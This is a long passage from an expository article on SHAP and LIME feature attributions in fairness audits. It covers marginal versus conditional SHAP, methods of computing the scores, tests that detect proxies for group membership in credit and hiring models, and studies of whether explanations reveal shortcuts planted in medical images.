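The auditor of the loan formula wants to know whether the postcode is a proxy for group membership. The marginal scores correctly show that the formula uses the postcode and that changing only the applicant's group would leave her loan score unchanged. But they don't show whether the postcode is a proxy, because they would still be −0.15 and 0 if flagged areas had the same mix of groups as everywhere else. The auditor would have to look up separately who lives in the flagged areas.

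The conditional scores do reflect the proxy. The group's −0.06 would shrink to zero if the flag matched group membership only half the time, as it would by chance. But the same −0.06 could mislead an auditor into accusing the lender of using group membership directly. Conditional SHAP can't always distinguish direct use from use of a proxy. If the flag and the group matched perfectly, it would give each feature −0.075 whether the formula used only the postcode or only the group. Marginal SHAP would give −0.15 to whichever one the formula used.

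Neither version measures how much worse group A does. Group A's average score is 0.53 and group B's is 0.77, a gap of 0.24. Conditional SHAP gives the group feature −0.06 for everyone in A and +0.06 for everyone in B. The difference is 0.12, half of the gap, because the other half of the shared credit goes to the postcode. The 0.53 in the table is just group A's average score, which the auditor could have calculated without SHAP.

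The attributions also depend on which features the auditor includes. If the auditor leaves out group membership, conditional SHAP assigns the full −0.15 to the postcode. Including it changes the postcode's share to −0.09, although the formula and the applicant are the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking duplicate of it. Two fairness audits of the same function can produce different numbers just because one counted the duplicate as a separate feature.

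### The dispute over the right version

Lundberg and Lee's paper is partly responsible for the confusion. They define SHAP values by the conditional formula, but because the conditional averages are hard to compute, they then assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional formula into the marginal one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two formulas agree only when the features are independent. In most loan files they aren't, so Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm calculates a different quantity from the one they define.

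Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think the algorithm is right and the theory is wrong. They distinguish an applicant's true characteristics from the values typed into the model. Group and postcode are correlated among real applicants, but the typed values are the only causes of the model's output, and we can change any one of them without changing the rest. To find out what the typed postcode does, we should set it and let the other inputs vary as usual, which is what the marginal formula describes. Conditioning on the postcode also shifts our expectations about every correlated input, so the postcode gets credit for their effects.

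Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional SHAP, and fairness is one of their examples. If an organisation must keep a feature out of its model and does so, conditional SHAP may still give that feature a large score, which would look like a violation. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

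They found a second fault in the version that takes its averages directly from the training records. If nobody else in the file has exactly this applicant's income, savings or debt, the only record that matches any of these values is her own. Whichever feature comes first in the order then accounts for the entire difference, so averaging over all the orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data made the scores of all ten features identical. Smoothing, which treats similar values as matches, reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

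Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the applicant with one explicitly chosen reference input. In the loan example, the postcode scores −0.30 against an unflagged applicant and 0 against another flagged applicant. Marginal SHAP averages such comparisons over the background data, so a background with half of each gives −0.15. An auditor therefore also has to check how the background data was chosen. A lender who drew it only from the applicant's own neighbourhood could report a postcode score of zero without changing the model.

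In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view, accepting the conditional formula as the definition of a Shapley value and regarding the independence assumption as an error to correct. They estimate the conditional averages either by fitting a standard family of distributions to the features or by giving more weight to training records that resemble the applicant. In simulations with three features and a linear model, their methods beat the usual algorithm once the correlations exceeded 0.05. In one harder simulation with ten features, they reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20.

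They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. They sorted the summaries into 12 groups of related features and added up the scores within each group. For one customer, their method found that one group raised the predicted probability of default more than any other, while the usual method found that the same group lowered it the most. A customer who asked why the bank had marked her down could therefore get opposite answers from two methods that are both called SHAP.

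The experiments don't settle the matter, because each side measured errors against its own definition of the correct score. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct score as the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is the marginal answer. Aas and colleagues treated the conditional answer as correct, and each group found the other's method inaccurate.

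Kumar and colleagues find serious faults in both versions. They grant that conditional SHAP can expose a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders avoided certain neighbourhoods. But it requires a model of how every subset of the features relates to the rest, and the scores then depend on that model too. Marginal SHAP, like LIME on tabular data, tests the model on invented people. If a loan file lists debt, income and the ratio between them, drawing the ratio separately creates applicants whose figures contradict each other. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be more or less arbitrary, but they still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but showed no bias on the artificial records used by Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm.

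They also show that a Shapley value can be uninformative even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each feature gets a score of 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 1 would give the same scores.

A third approach uses causal relationships in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores for a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. In the loan example, group membership would get −0.06 if it influences where people live, and 0 if a common cause explains both. Another proposal, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If group membership comes first, it gets −0.12 and the postcode gets −0.03. These scores are attractive for a discrimination case,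 but the auditor has to defend causal assumptions that may be impossible to confirm from the model and its data.

The disagreement continues in recent papers. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the marginal version that way. On the narrow question of which inputs the function responds to, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, so marginal SHAP is the safer starting point for a bias audit. The auditor can then test directly whether the high-scoring features predict group membership. This separates two findings that conditional SHAP combines into one number, although marginal SHAP still has the problem of invented people. Readers can't interpret the scores unless the report specifies which version of SHAP the auditor used.

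### Too many subsets

The loan example has two features and four subsets. Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so ten features have 1,024, twenty have about a million and sixty have about $10^{18}$. Each subset also requires an average over the background data. With 20 features and 100 background records, an exact calculation for one applicant takes about 100 million runs of the model. Efficient exact methods exist for some models, including decision trees, but nobody has one for neural networks in general.

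Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's answer to this, works on any model. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate to the outputs for partly hidden inputs:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

LIME's user chooses the kernel width, but in Kernel SHAP the formula fixes the weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression returns the exact Shapley values. With ten features, a subset of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five gets only 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly full subsets get the most weight because they come closest to showing what a feature does alone or when added to all the others. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces $\phi_0$ to equal the average prediction and the feature scores to add up to the difference between this prediction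 and the average.

With the conditional loan scores, knowing only the postcode lowers the expected score by 0.15, and knowing only the group lowers it by 0.12. These falls total 0.27, but the two SHAP values must add up to −0.15. Both subsets have the same weight, so the regression divides the excess of 0.12 equally, which gives −0.09 for postcode and −0.06 for group.

The regression saves time only if it can skip most subsets. Kernel SHAP samples subsets, choosing those with larger weights more often, and fills in the hidden features from the background data without regard to the visible ones. In its usual form, it therefore estimates marginal SHAP. The scores vary somewhat from run to run, as LIME's do, but vary less as the sample grows.

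### Deep SHAP's shortcut

Deep SHAP is faster, but it needs access to the network's internals. A deep network consists of many simple operations, and Shapley values are easy to compute for most of them. Deep SHAP computes these values separately for each operation and converts them into multipliers, which are the amounts of credit passed back per unit of difference from the average. It then multiplies them together from the output to the input, much as training programs trace errors back through a network.

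The speed depends on two approximations:

$$E[f(X) \mid x_S] \;\approx\; E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}])$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent. The second assumes that the model is linear, so that one run with average values can replace an average over many runs. The second step causes no error in the loan formula, where a flag of 0.5 gives 0.65, the true average. But deep networks contain thousands of points where the slope changes abruptly. Suppose part of a network outputs zero until its input reaches 5, and its output then rises by 1 for each further increase of 1 in the input. If the input is equally often 0 and 10, the average output is 2.5, but the output at the average input is 0.

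Because Deep SHAP works through a network piece by piece, its scores also depend on how the developer arranged the pieces. Sundararajan and Najmi return to $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all values at 1 and a reference of 0. If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases. So two networks that compute the same function can get different Deep SHAP scores, which can't happen with exact SHAP. An auditor with enough time could check a few Deep SHAP explanations against a long run of Kernel SHAP.

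### Better estimates and guaranteed ranges

Many estimators now sample subsets of features in pairs, where each subset contains the features the other leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. A Shapley value depends only on the differences between the predictions for these complementary subsets. For the loan, the postcode's score is half the difference between the prediction with both features known and with neither known, plus half the difference between the prediction with only the postcode known and with only the group known. In the conditional version that is −0.075 − 0.015 = −0.09. Anything that raises the predictions for both subsets in a pair equally has no effect on the scores, and paired sampling means the estimator doesn't have to account for it.

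Their own estimator, OddSHAP, uses this fact and also looks for combinations of features that matter jointly. They compared it with ten others on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, allowing roughly 100 subsets per feature, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. On the largest task, it used 11,126 of about $10^{30}$ possible subsets and had a mean squared error of 0.13, against 0.75 for an improved form of Kernel SHAP. But another method was more accurate on a text classifier with 14 tokens.

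This evidence is limited for anyone who audits deep learning models, because the only deep networks tested had 14 and 16 features. Measuring an error requires the true scores, which are easy to compute exactly for models based on decision trees, and all the tasks with 30 or more features used such models. One competing method, which ignores all interactions among five or more features, did very well on most of the tree models but badly on both networks, so accuracy on trees is a poor guide to accuracy on networks.

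Boetius and colleagues address this problem with VeriSHAP, a program that computes a guaranteed lower and upper limit for each marginal score of a neural network. It sorts the subsets into blocks, such as all those that include the postcode and exclude income. It then traces ranges of values through the network layer by layer to find limits on the output for a whole block at once. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the block on another feature and tries again. If the network behaves linearly within a block, the limits meet and the program doesn't need to check the subsets individually.

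On tabular data with 100 background records, an existing exact program ran out of memory beyond 20 features. VeriSHAP computed exact scores for up to 25 features, or about 33 million subsets, taking a median of 316 seconds at 25. With 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every score to within 10 per cent of the network's output, but couldn't reach 1 per cent within its ten-minute limit. It failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features alone doesn't predict whether it will work. For one image of a handwritten digit, cut into 64 patches, it found the exact scores in 34 seconds. This case was favourable because the reference was a single blank image and the output stayed the same across many subsets.

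Rough bounds on a feature's SHAP score may be enough for an audit. A score of −0.06, give or take 0.05, must be negative, while a score of −0.03 with the same margin could have either sign. The bounds are guaranteed only for one value function and one set of background data, so an auditor who picked the wrong ones would get correct bounds on a score that doesn't answer the audit's question. Conditional SHAP has an extra source of error because someone must first estimate how the features vary together, and more computation on the model can't remove the error in that estimate.

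### Hiding words from a language model

When a model's input is text, the features are usually tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The value function must then specify what input the model receives when some tokens are hidden, or "masked". Analysts can delete a token, replace it with a neutral placeholder, or fill the gap with words that fit the context.

These choices can change the scores considerably. In the sentence "The applicant was not reliable", deleting "not" reverses the meaning. Replacing it with a placeholder creates a kind of gap that may have been rare in the model's training data. Filling the gap from the context might produce "very" in one copy and "not" again in the next, so the output will probably change less on average. Drawing a replacement from unrelated documents, as marginal SHAP would, mostly produces nonsense.

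Fumagalli and colleagues' text task used 14-token excerpts from film reviews and replaced hidden tokens with fixed stand-ins. Each excerpt has 16,384 subsets of tokens, few enough to run the model on all of them. A 60-token paragraph has as many subsets as the largest table in the VeriSHAP tests, and a full job application has far more. Analysts can reduce the number by treating whole phrases or sentences as single features, but a sentence's score doesn't show which of its words affected the prediction.

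## Credit, income and hiring records: what attributions can show an auditor

SHAP and LIME work better on tables of incomes, debts and job histories than on text or photographs. Each column already has a name that a loan officer understands, so nobody has to decide what counts as a feature. A table with a dozen columns also has few enough subsets of columns to compute SHAP scores exactly. An auditor who knows each person's group can search thousands of explanations at once for proxies for group membership, instead of reading them one by one.

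### Guessing the group from the scores

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, turned this search into a statistical test with four steps.

1. Take people whose records played no part in training the model, and compute SHAP scores for each of them.
2. Train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these scores. Leave out the score of the protected feature itself.
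3. Try the inspector on new people and measure its AUC. This is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
4. Check whether the AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than sampling error would explain.

If it does, Mougan and colleagues conclude that the model violates equal treatment, which they define as

$$S(f, X) \perp Z$$

Here $S(f,X)$ is the full set of SHAP scores for a person with features $X$, $Z$ is the person's group, and $\perp$ denotes statistical independence.

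In the loan formula from the last section, marginal SHAP gave the postcode a score of −0.15 for flagged applicants, and it would give +0.15 for everyone else. Because 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have the flag, an inspector trained on these scores would have an AUC of 0.90. If the flag were equally common in both groups, the AUC would be 0.5.

The auditor could have got the same 0.90 from the loan scores alone, since only one feature affects them. SHAP adds information when features offset each other. Suppose a hiring model adds up a test mark and an interview mark. The men are all two points above average on the test and two below in the interview, and the women are the reverse. Everyone gets the same total, so the totals don't reveal anyone's sex. But the SHAP values are +2 and −2 for every man and −2 and +2 for every woman, so an auditor could use them to tell every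 man from every woman.

If two groups are treated equally, meaning that a person's full set of SHAP scores carries no information about their group, then both groups must get the same distribution of predictions. This is because the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so their sum can't carry information about the group either. However, two groups can get the same distribution of predictions without being treated equally.

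### Income, commuting and moving house

Mougan and colleagues first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records with three features, one of them correlated with group membership. When the outcome depended on that feature, the model learned to use it and the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. Otherwise, the AUC stayed near 0.5. A classifier trained on the raw features could predict the group in both cases. Unlike an audit of the data alone, the test can therefore show whether a model uses a proxy present in its data.

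They then trained boosted decision trees on American census records and compared racial groups in pairs. On the income data, all nine pairs they tested had AUCs significantly above 0.5, from about 0.60 to 0.80. Groups assigned at random gave an AUC of 0.501. The table compares the inspector with one that saw only the model's predictions.

| The model predicts | Groups compared | AUC from SHAP scores | AUC from predictions |
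|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| High income | Black and Mixed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address as last year | Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Being employed | Other and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |

In the last four rows, an auditor who compared only the predictions would have found little or no difference between the groups. The inspector's coefficients also indicate which features' scores help tell the groups apart, so the auditor can examine those features next. On the income data, education was important and weekly working hours were much less so.

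LIME can supply the scores instead of SHAP. On the artificial records it produced similar AUCs, but they were less stable and took considerably longer to compute. The timing comparison used TreeSHAP, a fast method that works only on decision trees, so an auditor of a neural network shouldn't expect SHAP to have the same speed advantage. Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP changed the AUC on the income data only in the sixth decimal place, but that comparison used linear models.

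### Reading the AUC

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the test's five authors, claims that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". This is too strong, because SHAP computes its scores from a person's inputs. If group membership is not among those inputs, two people with identical records always get identical scores. The hiring model above gives a point on the hiring test the same value for men and women. The inspector beats chance there because men and women have different marks, and the model uses the marks.

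Ferrara similarly objects that outcome metrics can flag a system as unfair when a protected attribute is merely correlated with a legitimate feature such as education. This objection applies equally to the equal-treatment test, which picked out education, among other features, in the income data.

So an auditor can conclude from a positive result that the groups differ on features this model uses, and can name those features. This is useful and often the start of a discrimination case. To call the difference unjustified, the auditor also has to argue that the lender or employer had no good reason to use those features. The AUC doesn't show whether they had a good reason, or why the groups differ.

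After a null result, she can say only that a particular inspector, on a particular sample, couldn't tell the groups apart by their scores, though a better inspector might. For one boosted-tree model, Mougan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.63 when the inspector was a decision tree and 0.82 when it was a logistic regression. In other cases, a decision tree does better. Suppose a model computes $x_1 - x_2$ from two yes-or-no features, and the values always match in one group and never match in the other. A decision tree could identify the group from the two SHAP scores every time, but a logistic regression would get an AUC of 0.5, because neither score is higher on average in either group.

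Small samples can also hide a real difference. Because the inspector isn't given the protected feature's own score, a model that used only race would pass. The auditor should test for direct use separately, by changing that feature and running the model again. Even a null result from a large sample and several inspectors would not rule out label bias.

### Seven companies and a credit bureau's files

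Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They must also check whether their models disadvantage protected groups and, if so, look for fairer alternatives. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school studied whether explanation tools help with these duties and reported the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023).

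The researchers used a nationally representative sample of consumer credit records from 2009 to 2017 and trained four models:

- a logistic regression
- a small neural network with a few of the available features
- a boosted-tree model
- a larger neural network with hundreds of features

Some companies in the study added their own models. Seven technology companies then applied their commercial tools to the same models, and the researchers ran the open-source tools SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the model performs.

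Nobody knows the true reasons behind a real credit model's decisions, so Blattner and colleagues compared the features each tool named with features picked at random and with features closely correlated to the named ones. If a tool had found the reasons for a rejection, improving those features should reduce the applicant's predicted risk of default more than improving the others would. If it had found the sources of a gap between groups, giving both groups the same distribution of those features should shrink the gap.

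Some tools passed these tests, even on the complex models, but others did no better than random features. No tool was best at every task, and the difference between good and bad tools was larger on the complex models. These results are encouraging for an auditor of deep networks, but they are also a warning, because a useless tool still produces a neat list of reasons. The random-feature comparison takes little effort, and an auditor could run it on her own explanations before relying on them.

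The better tools mostly agreed with one another, while the poor ones were more likely to be inconsistent. Many of the remaining disagreements arose because complex models split one reason into several features. A simple model may have one feature for missed mortgage payments, where a complex one has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two good tools may select different ones. When Blattner and colleagues grouped related features, most of these disagreements disappeared. If two tools select different features, an auditor should first check whether those features measure much the same thing.

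The study reports two limits. A tool can outperform a random choice of features and still miss the most important one. The credit bureau also required the researchers to mask the feature descriptions, so nobody could use knowledge of lending to judge whether a reason made sense.

Identifying the features behind a disparity was a poor guide to reducing it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a shorter paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested the companies' recommendations for making the models fairer. Two responses suggested dropping the features most closely related to the disparities. This made the models' predictions considerably worse but didn't make the models significantly fairer, probably because hundreds of other features carried much of the same information. Automated methods that searched many versions of a model for a better balance of accuracy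 and fairness did much better. These experiments used logistic regression, boosted trees and some of the companies' models, so they are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

### Explanations that fit some people worse

An explanation tool can work well on average but badly for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this with fidelity, the rate at which a simple surrogate gives the same answer as the model it explains. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets and explained the predictions with LIME. The table shows the neural networks' results in percentage points.

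| Data | Groups | Worst group below average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law students passing the bar | Race, five groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Deaths in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race, two groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps were much smaller for logistic regression on the first two datasets, as expected when a linear surrogate explains a nearly linear model. The group with the less accurate explanations isn't always the one an auditor would guess. In the census data, LIME's surrogates must have described the network's decisions about men less accurately than its decisions about women, because about two thirds of the people are men, and a gap of 20.6 points puts the worse group 6.9 points below average only if that group is the larger one.

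Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how such errors can mislead an auditor who judges a model's fairness from its surrogates:

$$\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B) = \bar{\varepsilon}_1 - \bar{\varepsilon}_2$$

$B$ is the model and $E$ is the explanation. Each gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs, and $\bar{\varepsilon}_1$ and $\bar{\varepsilon}_2$ are the explanation's average errors for the two groups. The hiring model advanced 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, a gap of 20 points. If the surrogates overstate the women's chances by an average of 8 points and are right on average about the men, the explanation will show a gap of 12 points.

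Only the average error matters here, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the census data, the gap in fidelity was 20.6 points, but the difference in average error was only 0.8 points. The surrogates would have reproduced the overall gap between men and women quite well but explained many individual men's results poorly. A tool with large fidelity gaps may be adequate for a report on groups but unsuitable for explaining a decision to the person it affects.

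SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used every feature, because its scores add up to the model's output by construction. This holds even if the scores don't help anyone understand the output, so it isn't evidence that SHAP works equally well for all groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues shortened the explanations to fewer features, as people often do to make them readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. Giving extra weight to the points that a first surrogate got wrong reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets but didn't remove them.

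They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations to choose law students. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the accuracy of decisions about men and women. With 60,000 applicants, the simulation implied more than 200 wrong decisions. But they based the officer's behaviour on experiments with a different task, so the figure illustrates a possible harm rather than estimating a real one.

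Auditors can also compare how stable explanations are across groups, and this comparison applies to SHAP even when fidelity is perfect. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) take a person's record and generate similar, plausible records that would change the model's decision. They keep the nearest ones, measure how far each feature's SHAP score shifts from the original record, and compare the shifts across groups. They tested this on neural networks, logistic regression and decision trees, using four datasets common in fairness research.

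SHAP scores must move somewhat when the prediction changes, because they have to add up to a different total. The groups may also lie at different distances from the decision boundary, so Käsbohrer and colleagues report that distance too. If one group's scores still shift much more after a small change, its members have less reason to treat an explanation as advice on, for example, which debt to pay off first.

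### Which rejections to review

An auditor with limited time needs to know which individual decisions to reopen. In Barach's audit, the protected features' share of a person's total attribution identified those decisions worse than chance. Barach got good results by resetting those features to the privileged group's values and measuring how much the score changed. Although the study is about hiring, it tested logistic regressions on census income records and, in a second test, on criminal-risk assessments.

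The protected share had an AUC of 0.265, far below 0.5. The model advanced only 12.8 per cent of people, so most were too far below the threshold for the reset to matter. Those near the threshold usually had strong education or long working hours, which add to the total attribution and make the protected share smaller. This is probably why the share ranked the cases backwards. Distance from the threshold, which uses no attributions, had an AUC of 0.883.

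The problem is more with the ratio than with SHAP. In a linear model, if the auditor compares each person with someone who has the privileged group's values, the SHAP scores of the protected features add up to exactly the change in output that resetting those features to these values produces. Comparing this sum with the person's distance to the threshold can therefore be informative even when the scores' share of the total is useless.

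The reset flipped 8.0 per cent of the census decisions, but not every flipped decision had harmed someone. Only 0.9 per cent were rejections that became acceptances. The rest were acceptances that became rejections, and these affected more than half of the people the model had accepted. Age may account for many of them, because the study treats people over forty as disadvantaged even though older workers tend to earn more.

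The size of the change was still a great help at first in finding the harmed applicants. Reviewing the top 1 per cent of decisions was enough to find half of them, compared with 32 per cent if the auditor started with members of disadvantaged groups. Finding 80 per cent required reviewing 34 per cent of all decisions. Reversing every flipped decision raised the disparate impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the reset did not change and which are correlated with sex.

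### More confident, no more accurate

Explanations also have to be useful to the people who read them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional SHAP, on 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. Participants judged whether cases were risky. The type of explanation varied at random, and some cases had none. The study covered 3,735 case reviews from five datasets, including real financial transactions.

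None of the eight versions changed the accuracy of decisions by a statistically significant amount. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. However, conditional SHAP raised the odds of reporting higher confidence to 1.58 times those without an explanation. Two other versions had similar effects, one based on counterfactual cases and one that replaced unknown features with their averages. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

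However, the effect varied a good deal. For marginal SHAP, the ratio was only 1.11, which is compatible with no effect. Common technical measures of quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. For instance, participants were less confident when they saw explanations concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume people prefer.

Most of the authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and these results reflect poorly on a product that includes such explanations. The models were logistic regressions and boosted trees, and the participants were looking for fraud and other risks rather than bias. But a clear chart may reassure a bias auditor just as easily. If the chart attributes someone's rejection to an employment gap, she can check this by removing the gap from the record and running the model again.

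## Medical images with planted artefacts: can explanations find an unknown shortcut?

An employment gap has its own column in a hiring record, so an auditor who sees a large score beside it knows what to check. An X-ray has only pixels, so the auditor gets a heatmap that marks the highest-scoring ones and has to work out what the network might be using. The students in the husky experiment managed this, but the snow was easy to see. Researchers have since run harder tests, in which they plant a shortcut and check whether someone who doesn't know what it is can find it from the explanations.

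Most of these tests used relatives of SHAP and LIME, not the two methods themselves. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these changes along a path from a reference image, often all black, to the real one. Its scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images, much as SHAP's scores sum to a difference from a baseline output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer, much like Deep SHAP. The results are therefore fairly good evidence about the fast versions of SHAP for deep networks, but weaker evidence about LIME and Kernel SHAP, which hide whole patches of an image.

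### A tag, two stripes and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help an engineer discover a shortcut she hadn't been told about. They imagined that she receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

They used hand X-rays showing five stages of development, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each set they chose one class and added an artefact to its training images: a small "MGH" hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They then trained a small network and a larger standard one, ResNet-50.

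A planted artefact is useful for the test only if the network has learned to rely on it. To check this, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the artefact $c$ that the network $f$ did not assign to the marked class $j$, added the artefact, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A network counted as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85, and as a clean model if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

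They tested four kinds of heatmap: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (which ignores negative signals on the way back through the network). They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The "ideal" heatmap in the table highlights only the artefact. All the figures are for hand X-rays.

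| Heatmaps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: shortcut model and ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image: clean model and ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: shortcut model and clean model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blurred image: shortcut model and ideal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

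On a tagged image, the shortcut model's heatmap highlights the tag, but the clean model's heatmap highlights it only somewhat less, even though that model ignores the tag. On the dog photographs, even this difference disappeared. With plain gradients, the similarity to the ideal was 0.71 for the shortcut model and 0.76 for the clean one, so an auditor who saw a highlighted tag would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

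All four methods did badly on the blur, scoring at most 0.35 on any of the three sets of images. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But the poor result is plausible, since Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhou and others that also found attributions ineffective for artefacts people can't easily see. Blur, like the sepia tone that LIME fails on, is also a quality of the pixels rather than an object, so even a heatmap that highlighted the right region wouldn't show the auditor what was wrong with it.

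The third row of the table matters most for an unknown shortcut, because someone who has never heard of the tag may well pick images without it. Three of the four scores are low, so the shortcut and clean models produced rather different heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps would not alert anyone. This seems right in practice, since an auditor usually has no clean version of the model to compare it with. But a low similarity score doesn't show whether the heatmaps contain a trace of the shortcut that a person can't see.

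### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tried two kinds of explanation that don't score pixels. One was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network's output for a class is to a concept the user defines with example pictures. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the wrist, certain finger joints and other parts a radiologist would inspect.

When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, TCAV correctly showed that the shortcut models responded to them. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. TCAV struggled with the blur even when they tested for it directly. When they supplied only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the shortcut and clean models. TCAV can therefore help an auditor confirm a shortcut only if she already suspects it.

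The other was training-point ranking, a form of training-data attribution that lists the most influential training images for a prediction. If the auditor starts from a tagged image, more tagged images appear near the top of the list, but if she starts from an ordinary image, the lists for shortcut and clean models don't differ significantly. She therefore has to choose a tagged image, which requires knowing or guessing that the tag matters.

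One common check on these lists was misleading. It measures the share of the most influential training images that have the same label as the test image, and a high share normally suggests that the network has learned something sensible. But the share rose in the shortcut models, probably because the tag and the label always went together.

### Two hundred people and ten breeds of dog

Similarity scores don't show how people would interpret the explanations, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

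| Shown with the predictions | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, no kind of explanation led people to reject it, and those shown influential training images gave the clean and shortcut models the same middling rating.

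Adebayo and colleagues are slightly too harsh in concluding that none of the methods were effective without a warning. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the shortcut model a 3 and the clean model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people a little uneasy about the shortcut model. But a rating of 3 is neutral and probably wouldn't stop a hospital from buying a network. The participants were also looking at images of dogs, so the study can't show how radiologists would do with X-rays.

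### A classifier in place of the auditor

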